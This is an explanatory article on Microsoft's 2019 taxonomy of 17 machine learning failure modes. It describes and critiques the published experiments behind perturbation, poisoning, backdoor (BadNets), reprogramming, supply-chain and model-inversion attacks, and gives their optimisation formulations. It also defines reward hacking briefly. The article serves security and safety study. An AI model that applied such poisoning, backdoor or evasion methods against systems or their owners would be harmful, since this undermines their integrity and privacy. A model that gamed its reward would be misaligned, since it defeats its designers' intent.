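# Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy of intentional and unintentional machine learning failures

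## What did Microsoft publish in 2019?

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), lists 17 ways in which a machine learning system can go wrong. Microsoft produced it with the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, a research centre at Harvard University. Eleven are attacks, in which a person tries to make the system fail or to get something out of it, and the other six are accidents. Attacks and accidents already had separate catalogues. The new taxonomy combined them in one list for software developers, security incident responders, lawyers and policymakers, most of whom do not work in machine learning research.

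### Models, queries and agents

In machine learning, a programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers based on examples, rather than spelling out each step as in ordinary software. During training, the procedure runs through the examples (the training data), compares the system's output with the wanted output, and shifts the numbers slightly to bring the two closer. The result is a model, a fixed calculation that turns an input into an output. Its owner then puts it to use, often as a web service, and people send it queries. Each query is one input, such as a photograph, and the answer may be a single label or a list of probabilities, one for each possible label.

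An attacker can change what a model learns by slipping examples into its training data. An attacker who can only send queries has to work with the finished model, looking for inputs it handles badly or answers that reveal more than the owner intended.

Many of the models in the taxonomy's examples are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. For example, a classifier might label X-ray images as normal or abnormal. It learns patterns that distinguish the two groups in its training images, and these may differ from the signs a radiologist looks for. Its answer may be unreliable for an image unlike any in the training data.

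Unlike a classifier, which only labels its inputs, a reinforcement learning agent takes actions in a simulated or real environment and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely. The reward is the agent's only information about what its designer wants. If a robot is rewarded only for getting a box across a room, nothing in its training teaches it to go around whatever is in the way.

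### Safety, security and access to the model

Security means protecting a system from people who try to misuse or damage it. Safety is freedom from harm that the system causes, intended or not. The two overlap. If somebody doctors an X-ray image and the patient gets the wrong treatment, both have failed. But the literature had treated them separately. Siva Kumar and colleagues point to two 2018 surveys of attacks and to two works on safety, a 2018 framework by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

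The taxonomy defines the three properties that security specialists use, as they apply to machine learning. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability means that authorised parties can access it. An outsider breaks confidentiality by working out whose scans a hospital used for training, integrity by replacing the model file with her own, and availability by flooding the service until the doctors cannot use it.

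The definition of integrity does not fit every attack listed under it. Adding noise to an X-ray changes the image but not the model, so calling this a loss of integrity is a stretch unless each incoming image counts as part of the system. The classification does work under a looser definition of integrity that includes whether people can rely on the system's answers.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know. The taxonomy defines a black-box attack as one in which she has no direct access to the training data, does not know the algorithm and cannot read the model's source code; she sends queries and observes the answers. In a white-box attack, she knows the algorithm *or* can read the source code. Someone who knows only that a service uses a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions) would therefore qualify, even though she cannot calculate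 its answers without the tree itself. The taxonomy presents the black-box or white-box label as a field for attacks in general, but only the first four entries on Microsoft's web page have it.

### Where the taxonomy came from

Five people wrote the taxonomy: Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover of Microsoft, David O'Brien and Salomé Viljoen of the Berkman Klein Center, and Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School.

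Microsoft had already written about the subject on its own in *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*, a paper it presented in February 2019 (Microsoft, 2019). The paper dealt entirely with security engineering and treated privacy and ethics as neighbouring fields. It set out five engineering challenges, one of which was to tell malicious input from unexpected "black swans", as summarised in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). An engineer working on that challenge needs some account of accidents, because strange input is an accident if nobody is attacking.

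In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018), four of the five authors (all but Snover) had already asked how American law would treat attacks on machine learning. The paper examined computer crime, copyright and liability law, and found that the answer depended on the attack. Tampering with a model during a download appeared to be a clear violation of the federal anti-hacking statute, but rebuilding a model from its answers probably did not infringe copyright. The paper's discussion of negligence covered both an attack and an accident, a year before the taxonomy came out. It observed that courts had no industry standard for protection against adversarial examples (inputs crafted to mislead a model) or reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted.

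The first version of the taxonomy dates from 2018. The authors revised it after asking security and machine learning teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, a standards organisation and governments how they would use it. When software developers and lawyers were shown a machine learning failure, they often matched it to a traditional software attack such as data exfiltration, the copying of data out of a network. This comparison is misleading. In model inversion, for example, an attacker asks a model questions and works out private training data from its answers. An engineer who thinks of this as exfiltration will look for an intruder and a stolen file, and may find neither. The authors do not report how many people they consulted or how often the confusion came up, so the observation reflects practitioners' experience and is not a measurement. The confusion explains why they keep stressing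 how these failures differ from ordinary software failures.

The taxonomy's web page is dated November 2019, and *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites it under 11 November. Microsoft announced it publicly on 6 December in *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems* (2019). The company wrote that hundreds of papers already existed, but their inconsistent vocabulary made them less useful to the people who run and defend real systems. It presented the taxonomy as the main one of three publications, and the other two build on it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* is a guide to working out who might attack a system and how. The "bug bar" by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) is a table for judging how severe a reported flaw is.

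Siva Kumar and colleagues name three needs that the taxonomy should meet:

- Developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers needed a common vernacular. The authors count more than 200 papers on attacks in the preceding two years alone, too many even for practitioners to follow.
- Engineers needed something to build into the practices they already had. The authors wanted "tangible engineering outcomes" and not only a teaching aid, and they report that Microsoft changed its Security Development Lifecycle, the process by which it builds security into its products, for the whole organisation.
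- Lawyers and policymakers needed a vocabulary for regulation, with which to ask whether existing law captures a given harm, what older legal regimes did about similar harms, and where civil liberties call for special care.

The common vocabulary and the legal vocabulary are hard to separate because lawyers and policymakers read both. The engineering aim is more distinctive, and it is why Microsoft published the two companion documents.

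### The definitions and the 17 entries

An intentional failure is one "caused by an active adversary attempting to subvert the system to attain her goals". The paper lists three such goals: a wrong classification, private training data, or the algorithm itself. Entry 6 in its list of failures fits none of them. There, an attacker gains the use of somebody else's model by making it do a different job, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups.

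The wording for an unintentional failure varies. In the body of the document, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe" outcome. The abstract of the preprint edition uses "inherently unsafe" instead, and in the December announcement the results only "might be unsafe". "Formally correct" suits reward hacking well, because the agent did maximise the number it was given, even though it was the wrong number. The phrase doesn't suit a classifier that mislabels a foggy photograph, because the label is false, unless "correct" means that the software ran as its programmers wrote it, with no bug and no intruder. "Inherently unsafe" avoids this problem but gives a reader less to test a case against. Neither phrase really describes entry 17, incomplete testing, which is something people failed to do before the system produced any outcome.

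| No. | Entry | Meaning | What the failure compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perturbation attack | An attacker subtly changes an input to get the answer she wants | Integrity |
| 2 | Poisoning attack | An attacker contaminates the training phase so that the trained model misbehaves | Integrity |
| 3 | Model inversion | An attacker recovers private features or training data through careful queries | Confidentiality |
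| 4 | Membership inference | An attacker finds out whether a given record was in the training data | Confidentiality |
| 5 | Model stealing | An attacker rebuilds a working copy of the model from its answers to queries | Confidentiality |
| 6 | Reprogramming the system | A specially crafted query turns the model to a task its makers did not intend | Integrity, availability |
| 7 | Adversarial example in the physical domain | An attacker makes a real object, such as special eyewear, that misleads the model | Integrity |
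| 8 | Malicious provider recovering training data | A provider of machine learning queries the customer's model and recovers the customer's data | Confidentiality |
| 9 | Attacking the supply chain | An attacker tampers with a ready-made model that others download and reuse | Integrity |
| 10 | Backdoor | A malicious party to whom the customer outsources training plants behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | Confidentiality, integrity |
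| 11 | Exploiting software dependencies | An attacker uses an ordinary software flaw in code on which the system relies | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| 12 | Reward hacking | A reinforcement learning system acts in unintended ways because the stated reward differs from the true one | Safety of the system |
| 13 | Side effects | A reinforcement learning system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | Safety of the system |
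| 14 | Distributional shifts | The system cannot adapt to an environment that differs from the one in which its developers prepared it | Safety of the system |
| 15 | Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an input that no attacker has altered | Safety of the system |
| 16 | Common corruption | The system cannot handle everyday distortions such as tilting, zooming or noise | Safety of the system |
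| 17 | Incomplete testing | Developers do not test the system in the realistic conditions it will meet | Safety of the system |

The taxonomy lists four attacks as compromising only integrity and four as compromising only confidentiality. It lists availability for two attacks, never alone. Even by the taxonomy's own descriptions, that is probably too few. It divides poisoning into a targeted kind, which makes the model misclassify particular examples, and an indiscriminate kind, which aims to make the system unavailable, but the entry for poisoning lists only integrity.

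In the web page's summary of entry 15, the system fails "owing to hard negative mining", which makes the mining sound like a cause. Hard negative mining is a method of searching through inputs for difficult ones that the model gets wrong. The entry's longer description correctly refers to an input that somebody found by this method.

### What the authors left out

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* prescribes no technical remedies. Its authors argue that a defence depends on the scenario, who might attack and how the system is built, so a general list cannot provide one. This is reasonable, but it limits what the taxonomy can do alone. An engineer who recognises her problem in entry 5 knows its name and has seen an example, but must go to the threat-modelling guide for countermeasures. Microsoft describes some of those as steps it already uses to protect its own products. The authors also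 call the taxonomy a living document, which they expect to change as the threats do.

The taxonomy describes accidents in less detail than attacks. For each of the eleven attacks, it records the security property threatened, the attacker's knowledge, and whether the attacker breaks traditional rules of access. The authors drop the last two fields for accidents, which have no attacker, and add no others. The remaining field reads "safety of the system" for all six accidents, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that breaks furniture from a classifier that fails in fog. Each accident otherwise has only a name, a short description, and an example or a pointer to one, so someone responsible for safety can't sort the accidents the way a security engineer can sort the attacks. The authors could have recorded, for instance, whether the fault lies in the goal, the data or the testing, or how much harm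 each accident can do.

### Two editions

The taxonomy exists as a page on Microsoft's site and as a preprint. The web page numbers the entries from 1 to 17, while the preprint restarts the numbering at the unintentional failures, so reward hacking is number 12 on the web page and number 1 in the preprint. This discrepancy illustrates the need for a request published on Shostack + Friends Blog in January 2020, that models of this kind have names and version numbers so people can discuss them precisely.

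The web page is worded more carefully than the preprint in at least one place. Entry 17 contrasts a stop sign knocked down by the wind with an attacker who deliberately makes a perturbation. In the preprint this attacker perturbs "the model", but on the web page she perturbs the system's inputs, which is what entry 1 describes.

The preprint is more reliable than the web page for tracing the sources of the examples. Most reference numbers in the web page's tables restart from 1, so they don't match the bibliography below them, which runs to 26. The X-ray example, for instance, cites number 1, which is a general survey of attacks in the bibliography, while the X-ray study is number 7. The bibliography also skips number 18, where the source for entry 8 should be by the same count.

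Lawyers lose the most by reading the web page instead of the preprint, because the web page gives only a yes or no on whether an attacker violates access. The preprint includes commentary alongside the attacks. For the supply-chain attack (entry 9), this commentary raises three open questions: whether a site that hosts models fails in its duty of care if it does not check them for tampering, whether prosecutors can punish the person who tampered under the anti-hacking statute, and whether a developer who unknowingly builds on a tampered model is liable for the damage to her customers.

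## How do the attacks that change a model's behaviour work?

Seven of the taxonomy's eleven attacks make a model do something its owner does not want. In perturbation (entry 1), reprogramming (entry 6) and physical adversarial examples (entry 7), the attacker manipulates the inputs to a finished model. In poisoning (entry 2) and backdoors (entry 10), she tampers with the training, and in the supply-chain and software attacks (entries 9 and 11), with files and code that the user relies on. Siva Kumar and colleagues illustrate each entry with a published experiment. They misdescribe several of these experiments, and some of the mistakes affect how dangerous a reader would think the attacks are.

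### Small changes to an input

A classifier in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label. Training fixes the boundaries between the regions, but it only checks them at the training examples. An image that looks like a clear case to a person can therefore lie very close to a boundary, in a direction that ordinary variation between photographs rarely takes. A perturbation attack searches for such a direction. If $F$ is the model, $X$ the original input and $r$ the change, the attacker wants

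$$F(X + r) \neq F(X), \qquad \|r\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\|r\|$ is the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the largest change she allows herself, usually one that a person would not notice. If she wants a particular wrong answer $t$, she replaces the first condition with $F(X + r) = t$, which is harder to meet.

An attacker who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) can calculate a good $r$, which works better than trying changes at random. Training involves calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The same calculation, with the weights fixed and the pixels as the variables, shows which way to change each pixel to increase the error. Each change is too small to see, but an image has many thousands of pixels, and the effects of the changes add up. An attacker without the weights can train her own model for the same task and attack that one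 instead, because an input that misleads one model often misleads another.

The taxonomy's first example is an X-ray to which researchers added noise, which changed the prediction from normal to abnormal. The source for this example, *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018), contains no X-rays. Paschali and colleagues tested three models that sort photographs of skin lesions into ten classes and three that outline structures in MRI scans of the brain. The skin image they show in detail is a malignant melanoma that the model mislabels, which is a different danger from labelling a healthy scan as diseased.

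The word "noise" is the more serious mistake, because Paschali and colleagues set out to show that these perturbations are not like noise. They made a second set of images with random noise, matched so that they were as similar to the originals as the attacked images were. The table gives accuracy for the skin models and the Dice score for the brain models. The Dice score measures how much the area a model marks overlaps with the correct one (100 is a perfect match).

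| Model | Task | Original images | Random noise | Adversarial images (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | Skin | 71.0 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| InceptionV4 | Skin | 81.0 | 76.1 | 63.3 |
| MobileNet | Skin | 80.0 | 64.7 | 56.4 |
| SegNet | Brain | 84.2 | 59.5 | 47.0 |
| UNet | Brain | 86.2 | 75.9 | 45.3 |
| DenseNet | Brain | 86.1 | 84.8 | 66.7 |

DenseNet lost about one point to noise and 19 to the attacks, which is consistent with the paper's claim. MobileNet and SegNet fit the claim less well. Both lost more points to plain noise than the attacks took off beyond that, so a good part of their loss came from a general fragility, not from an attacker. These figures are averages, and the individual results varied widely. Under the most damaging of the three attacks on the skin models, MobileNet's accuracy fell as low as 21.3%.

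The attacked images came from separately trained models, so the taxonomy's "black-box" label is fair here. The taxonomy leaves out a practical lesson from the study. InceptionV3 was the least accurate of the three skin models on the original images but lost the least accuracy under attack, and a hospital that compared the models only on ordinary test images would have ranked it last. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), which uses a chest X-ray classifier as its example, treats accuracy under perturbation as a precondition for widespread use of such models.

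### Text and speech

Text is harder to perturb than an image because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace, insert, delete or swap whole characters. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) used the model's weights to estimate which edit would harm the translation most, and compared this with random edits. Their models translated TED talks from German, French and Czech into English.

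The weights helped only slightly when the attacker wanted to spoil a translation in general, as random edits did nearly as well. The German model scored about 32 on clean text on BLEU, the usual quality score, which compares a translation with a human one. One edit to each word lowered the score to between 4 and 6 with the weights, and to between 4 and 7 without them. The weights helped much more when the attacker wanted to remove one chosen word and leave the rest of the sentence alone. In German, this took an average of 1.9 character changes with the weights and 6.5 without, and using the weights cut the number of queries to about a quarter.

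Replacing the word with another one was harder still. Attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often when the new word was the model's hundredth choice for that position as when it was the second choice. In one successful attack, changing a few letters in the German word for "psychotherapist" made the English translation call the man a psychopath.

According to the taxonomy, this attack "can suppress specific word or can even remove the word completely", but these are the same thing. The taxonomy omits the paper's second kind of attack, replacement, which Ebrahimi and colleagues consider much more dangerous. Its general definition, in which the attacker "stealthily" modifies the query, also fits text only loosely. Anyone who reads the German will see the misspelled word, so the attack stays hidden only if nobody reads the original or if readers think the change is a typo.

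Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested a defence called adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks during training and trains the model to answer them correctly. This tripled the training time. It raised the French model's score under the weight-based attack from 5.4 to 31.9, and the model's score on clean text barely fell. But the model scored only 7.8 on a harsher form of random scrambling that was not in its training. Training on a mix of several kinds of damage gave the best results overall, but a developer can only include the kinds she has thought of.

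For speech, the taxonomy's source is Carlini and Wagner (2018), *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They looked for the quietest sound $\delta$ that, added to a recording $x$, makes the system write down a phrase $t$ of the attacker's choice:

$$\text{minimise the loudness of } \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x + \delta) = t$$

$C$ is the speech-to-text system, here Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. For each of 100 recordings, they chose ten wrong transcriptions at random, and the attack produced every one of them letter for letter. On average the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. They could also make the system transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences, and speech as silence.

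The taxonomy describes the altered audio in Carlini and Wagner's attack as a waveform that "can be exactly replicated" yet transcribes differently, but an exact copy would get the same transcription. They claim a similarity of over 99.9%, and the remaining difference changes the transcription.

Their success rate also depends on the attacker knowing everything about the model and feeding the file straight into it, without playing it through a loudspeaker and recording it again, both of which make the attack easier. The taxonomy adds that the attack "may be extended" to the black-box case. In the paper, this is an untested expectation based on earlier results with images.

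### Objects in front of a camera

The second condition matters even more for images. If someone prints a perturbed picture and photographs it, the angle, the lighting and the camera's own noise all alter the pixels, and they often destroy the attack. Entry 7 covers attacks that survive this. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem by building the variation into the search. Their method looks for one pattern that works on average over a whole range of viewing conditions:

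$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\big[\log P(t \mid v(x'))\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the altered object, $v$ is one way of viewing it, drawn at random from the range $V$, and $P(t \mid v(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label $t$ for that view. The formula above omits a term that keeps the object looking like the original. For solid objects, $V$ included different distances, rotations, lighting and backgrounds, as well as the 3D printer's colour errors.

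Researchers printed a turtle and a baseball, both altered to fool an image classifier, and took 100 photographs of each from many angles. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in two. The attack worked less often on the baseball, which the classifier labelled as espresso, the target, in 59 photographs and as a baseball in ten. The classifier identified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

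Researchers printed a turtle that an image recognition system took for a rifle. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review from the same month as the taxonomy, reports this correctly, but Siva Kumar and colleagues reverse it in the taxonomy and describe a printed rifle taken for a turtle. The difference matters for building security because the actual result would cause a false alarm, whereas the reversed one would let a weapon past the camera.

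The method doesn't favour one direction, since Athalye and colleagues picked their target labels at random, so the taxonomy's version may well be possible. But someone would have to test it, because none of the ten objects they modelled was a gun and their success varied a good deal between objects. The taxonomy's bibliography also credits the paper to Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, but Athalye's co-authors were Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok.

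The other example under entry 7 is a pair of glasses that defeats face recognition, from *Adversarial Generative Nets* by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), they collected many pictures of real glasses and trained a second model to generate frames that would both look like the real ones and mislead the face recogniser. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that the targets were two face-recognition models, VGG-Face and OpenFace.

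An attacker on a watch list can use such glasses for dodging, where the system fails to recognise her. She can also use them for impersonation, where the system takes her for a particular other person, for example to get through a locked door. In an earlier experiment by Sharif's group, the system identified Lujo Bauer as the actress Milla Jovovich when he wore patterned frames. The taxonomy's description, that the system can "no longer recognize the faces correctly", doesn't distinguish between dodging and impersonation.

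The taxonomy defines entry 7 as an input that a malicious person sends only to mislead the system, which describes the altered skin photographs of entry 1 equally well. The entries are easier to tell apart by what the attacker controls, because in entry 1 she supplies the file, whereas in entry 7 she supplies an object and somebody else's camera makes the file. The second attack is harder, but she doesn't need a way to send data to the system.

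### Giving a model another job

Reprogramming, entry 6, also works through the input, but the attacker uses it to make the model perform a task of her own choosing. The taxonomy cites *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), in which Gamaleldin Elsayed, Ian Goodfellow and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made an image classifier count squares.

A classifier can only output the labels it has. To make it count the squares in a picture without changing its weights, an attacker assigns numbers to some of those labels, then adds a pattern to the picture that makes the model output the label for the correct number. The same pattern has to work for every picture of squares, so that she can compute it once and reuse it. It does not have to be subtle, because only she sees the input and output.

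Siva Kumar and colleagues write that the researchers repurposed "ImageNet, a system used to classify" images. ImageNet is a large dataset of labelled photographs used to train and test classifiers, and the researchers repurposed a network trained on it. A developer who takes the sentence literally might wrongly conclude that she is safe because her product does not use ImageNet.

In the taxonomy's more practical example, which is hypothetical, an attacker sends sign-up puzzles to an online photo service's classifier and uses the solutions to open accounts for spam. The taxonomy lists a loss of availability, but the service still works for its other customers unless the extra queries crowd them out. The owner certainly loses computing time, which doesn't clearly count as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

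### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far don't change the model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, so the owner trains a bad model.

The taxonomy's main example comes from Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), *Manipulating Machine Learning*, who studied linear regression, a simple method that predicts a number as a weighted sum of the known facts about a case. They describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another:

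$$\max_{D_p} \; W(D', \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup D_p, \theta)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The owner looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest error $L$ on her data, without knowing that it contains both good records $D$ and poisoned records $D_p$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned records to maximize the resulting model's error $W$ on clean data $D'$. This is difficult because every change to a poisoned record also changes the trained model, and the attacker has to anticipate that change.

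One of their three datasets concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Its safe range is narrow, so the dose matters a great deal. The model predicted a patient's weekly dose from facts such as age, genetic variants and other medication. According to the taxonomy, poisoning 8% of the data "changed dosage by 75.06% for half of patients". The figure is in the paper, but it needs some unpacking:

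- No patient took a different dose. The percentage is the difference between the dose that the clean model predicted and the dose that the poisoned model predicted for the same person.
- The number is almost certainly a median, so that half of the patients had a change of *at least* 75.06%. Jagielski and colleagues sometimes call such figures averages, but the table behind their main results lists quantiles. The median dose before the attack was 30 milligrams a week, and a change of 75% to such a dose would be more than 22 milligrams.
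- The 8% is a share of a small training set. The researchers used 1,400 records from each dataset and trained on a third of them, so the attacker would have had to slip in about 40 false patients.

With 20% of the data poisoned, half of the doses predicted by LASSO, a common kind of regression, changed by at least 139%, and a tenth changed by at least 359%. Changes this large would do terrible harm if a doctor followed them, but they are also easy to notice. A subtler attack on a few chosen patients might be the greater risk in a hospital, and Jagielski and colleagues left that for later work. They studied only indiscriminate poisoning, which they classify as an *availability* attack, but the taxonomy uses their experiment to illustrate an entry that it lists under integrity alone.

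The "black-box" label is doubtful as well. The warfarin results come from the stronger of the paper's two new attacks, which needs detailed information about the training. The paper also reports a version it calls black-box, in which the attacker cannot see the real dataset and uses a substitute. This version did about as much damage on the medical data. But the attacker still knows the learning algorithm, and under the taxonomy's definition that alone makes an attack white-box. The paper's other attack, which is faster and usually somewhat weaker, does not depend on the exact algorithm and is closer to black-box.

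Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM. It fits a model, keeps the records that best agree with it, fits a new model to those, and repeats this until nothing changes. The error stayed within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. The older methods they compared it with did far worse, and some did worse than no defence at all. However, TRIM takes the number of poisoned records as an input, which a real victim would have to guess.

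*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) studied the warfarin problem again, poisoning only 2% of the data and testing a related defence, iTrim. iTrim considerably reduced the number of patients with an unacceptable dose. Both studies used small models that predict a single number, so their percentages should not be applied to a model that learns from billions of web pages.

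The taxonomy's other example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations its users had tainted.

### Backdoors

Any clean test can expose a poisoned dosing model, because the model does badly on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built compromised models that pass such a test. In their scenario, a customer who lacks the computers to train an image classifier sends her data and a description of the network to an outside firm, which returns the trained weights. She does not fully trust the firm, so she keeps some labelled images to herself and accepts the model only if it is accurate enough on them.

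A malicious trainer wants the model to be as accurate as an honestly trained one on ordinary images, but to give wrong answers on any image that contains a trigger, a feature that the trainer has chosen and keeps secret. The customer has specified the model's structure and would notice if the trainer added a second network to detect the trigger and override the first, so the same weights have to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues achieved this mainly by poisoning the training data with examples that taught the network to connect the trigger with a false label. Unlike an ordinary poisoner, their attacker ran the whole training process, so she could also change its settings or even set weights by hand.

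They tried this first on handwritten digits and then on American street signs. When a stop sign had a trigger sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, the classifier labelled it as a speed-limit sign. On signs without the sticker, its accuracy was less than 1% below that of a normally trained model, so a customer who tested it on her own images would have had no reason to reject it.

Next they took the American model and retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, as a developer who had downloaded it might do without knowing about the trigger. The retrained model's accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. The surviving backdoor was cruder than the original, because the trigger caused more mistakes but no longer produced one chosen answer.

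A sticker can also fool a classifier that has no backdoor, as in entry 7, but then the pattern depends on the model's weaknesses. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger, including an object that looks ordinary on a street. Gu and colleagues therefore expect backdoors to remain possible even if a defence against adversarial examples is found. Networks classify images by responding differently to different features, so a defence that prevented this would also stop them from recognising signs.

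The taxonomy describes this experiment accurately, and its definition of a backdoor follows the paper almost word for word, but the surrounding material contains some slips. The preprint's summary table says the provider plants a backdoor in an algorithm "that doesn't work unless triggered", but a backdoored model is meant to work very well until it is triggered. The web page corrects this. The taxonomy also mentions an extension to "text processing systems" in which the trigger is the speaker's accent, which can only mean speech systems. It lists confidentiality among the things a backdoor compromises, though the street-sign model revealed no information.

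Entries 2 and 10 differ more in the attacker's position than in the technique. Someone who slipped stickered stop signs into a public collection of images could plant much the same backdoor without any contact with the customer. Under the taxonomy's wording, this would be targeted poisoning, because entry 10 requires the malicious party to do the training. Jagielski and colleagues also note that targeted poisoning and backdoors are similar. The distinction is still useful because it helps a company decide whether to check its data or its contractor.

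### Tampered downloads and ordinary software flaws

Many developers download a finished model, often from a public collection, and adapt it to their own task instead of hiring someone to train one. Entry 9 covers an attacker who tampers with such a model, but the taxonomy gives two different accounts of where she does it. In the summary, she interferes with the model while somebody is downloading it. In the detailed entry, she attacks the copy that the collection hosts. The second attack is more serious because one change reaches every later user.

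The example concerns the SHA1 hashes of models in the Model Zoo, a collection for a software framework called Caffe. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. If the author publishes a model's hash, a user can calculate it again after downloading the model and compare the two. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that one model in the collection did not match its published hash and that 22 had no hash.

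The taxonomy treats the mismatch as a sign of tampering. It could be, but a mismatch would also occur if an author uploaded a new version and forgot to update the hash. An attacker could have changed the 22 models that have no hash without being noticed. This is a weakness, but the missing hashes are not evidence that anyone changed the models. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one its publisher released, so a file with a backdoor planted by the publisher would still pass.

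The taxonomy also describes the attacker as checking in "malicious code". In the attack that Gu and colleagues describe, however, the backdoor is in the model's weights, which are a long list of numbers, so a programmer who reviewed the accompanying code line by line would find nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues warn that developers often obtain models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored one. Their experiment with the Swedish signs is the best evidence that the danger persists after a developer adapts the model.

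In entry 11 the attacker exploits bugs in the ordinary software that a machine learning system runs on, such as the code that opens image files or does arithmetic quickly, rather than the learning itself. The taxonomy's example is a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than fits in the memory set aside for it and writes the excess over whatever is stored next to it. An attacker who controls the excess may be able to crash the program or take it over. This is the only entry for which the taxonomy lists confidentiality, integrity and availability together, which fits, since someone who controls the program can read the data, change the answers or switch the service off.

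In the taxonomy's scenario, an attacker sends a corrupt image to a recognition system, and a bug in one of the underlying components makes the system misclassify it. The preprint's footnote for this scenario cites Ortega and Maini's framework for AI safety, which is an unlikely source. The intended source is probably *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* by Qixue Xiao and colleagues, which the preprint cites for entry 9.

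The scenario shows why entry 11 belongs in the list even though nothing about it is specific to machine learning. From the outside it looks like a perturbation attack, since somebody sends a strange image and gets a wrong label back. An incident responder has to find out which attack occurred before she can fix the problem, because retraining the model wouldn't fix the software bug and a software update wouldn't stop a perturbation attack.

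## How do the attacks that extract data or models work?

The four remaining attacks expose the model owner's information but leave the model about as accurate as before. Model inversion (entry 3), membership inference (entry 4) and the malicious provider (entry 8) reveal something about the training data, and model stealing (entry 5) gives the attacker a working copy of the model. These attacks are possible because a model's answers depend on its weights, which depend on the training data. Most of the experiments also use confidence values, the probabilities that many services return for the possible labels. These reveal far more than the label alone.

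### Filling in a missing fact

Researchers use the name "model inversion" for two different attacks. In the first, the attacker knows most of a person's record and works out a missing entry. In the second, she knows only a label, such as a name, and reconstructs a typical input for it.

Matt Fredrikson and others first demonstrated the attack on a model that suggests doses of warfarin, the drug in the poisoning experiment. Their attacker knows a patient's dose $y$ and facts such as his age and medical history, and she wants to know a genetic marker, $x_1$. She runs the model once for each possible value $v$ of the marker and picks the value that best explains the dose:

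$$\hat{x}_1 = \arg\max_{v} \; \text{err}\big(y, f(v, x_2, \dots, x_d)\big) \cdot p(v)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\text{err}$ is high when the model's answer is close to the patient's known dose, and $p(v)$ is how common the value $v$ is. The attacker has to try every value, so the method only works if there are few possible values.

The taxonomy cites a later paper, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015), which describes an attack on a model built from a survey about steak. The news site FiveThirtyEight had asked 553 people how they like their steak cooked and about risky behaviour, including whether they had cheated on a partner. The researchers discarded everyone who had skipped the steak question or the cheating question, which left 332 people. Somebody had used BigML, a commercial machine learning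 service, to publish a decision tree trained on the survey, and the researchers used the tree to work out who had admitted to cheating. Their white-box attacker could also see how many training records had followed each path through the tree.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 86.4% | 100% | 21.1% |
| Black-box attack | 85.8% | 85.7% | 21.1% |
| Always guess "No" | 82.9% | 0% | 0% |

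Precision is the share of the attacker's "Yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of the real "Yes" answers that she found. The percentages imply that about 57 people had admitted to cheating and that each attack found about 12 of them. The black-box attack also produced wrong "Yes" guesses for about two others.

The attack missed four out of five cheaters. The preprint of the taxonomy quotes the description of this experiment at length but leaves out the result, so a reader may well assume that the attack exposed most of them. The white-box attacker made no false accusations, so the dozen people she identified had all cheated. On a second survey, with 16,127 usable responses, she again made no false accusations when guessing who had watched X-rated films, but she found only 0.7% of those who had.

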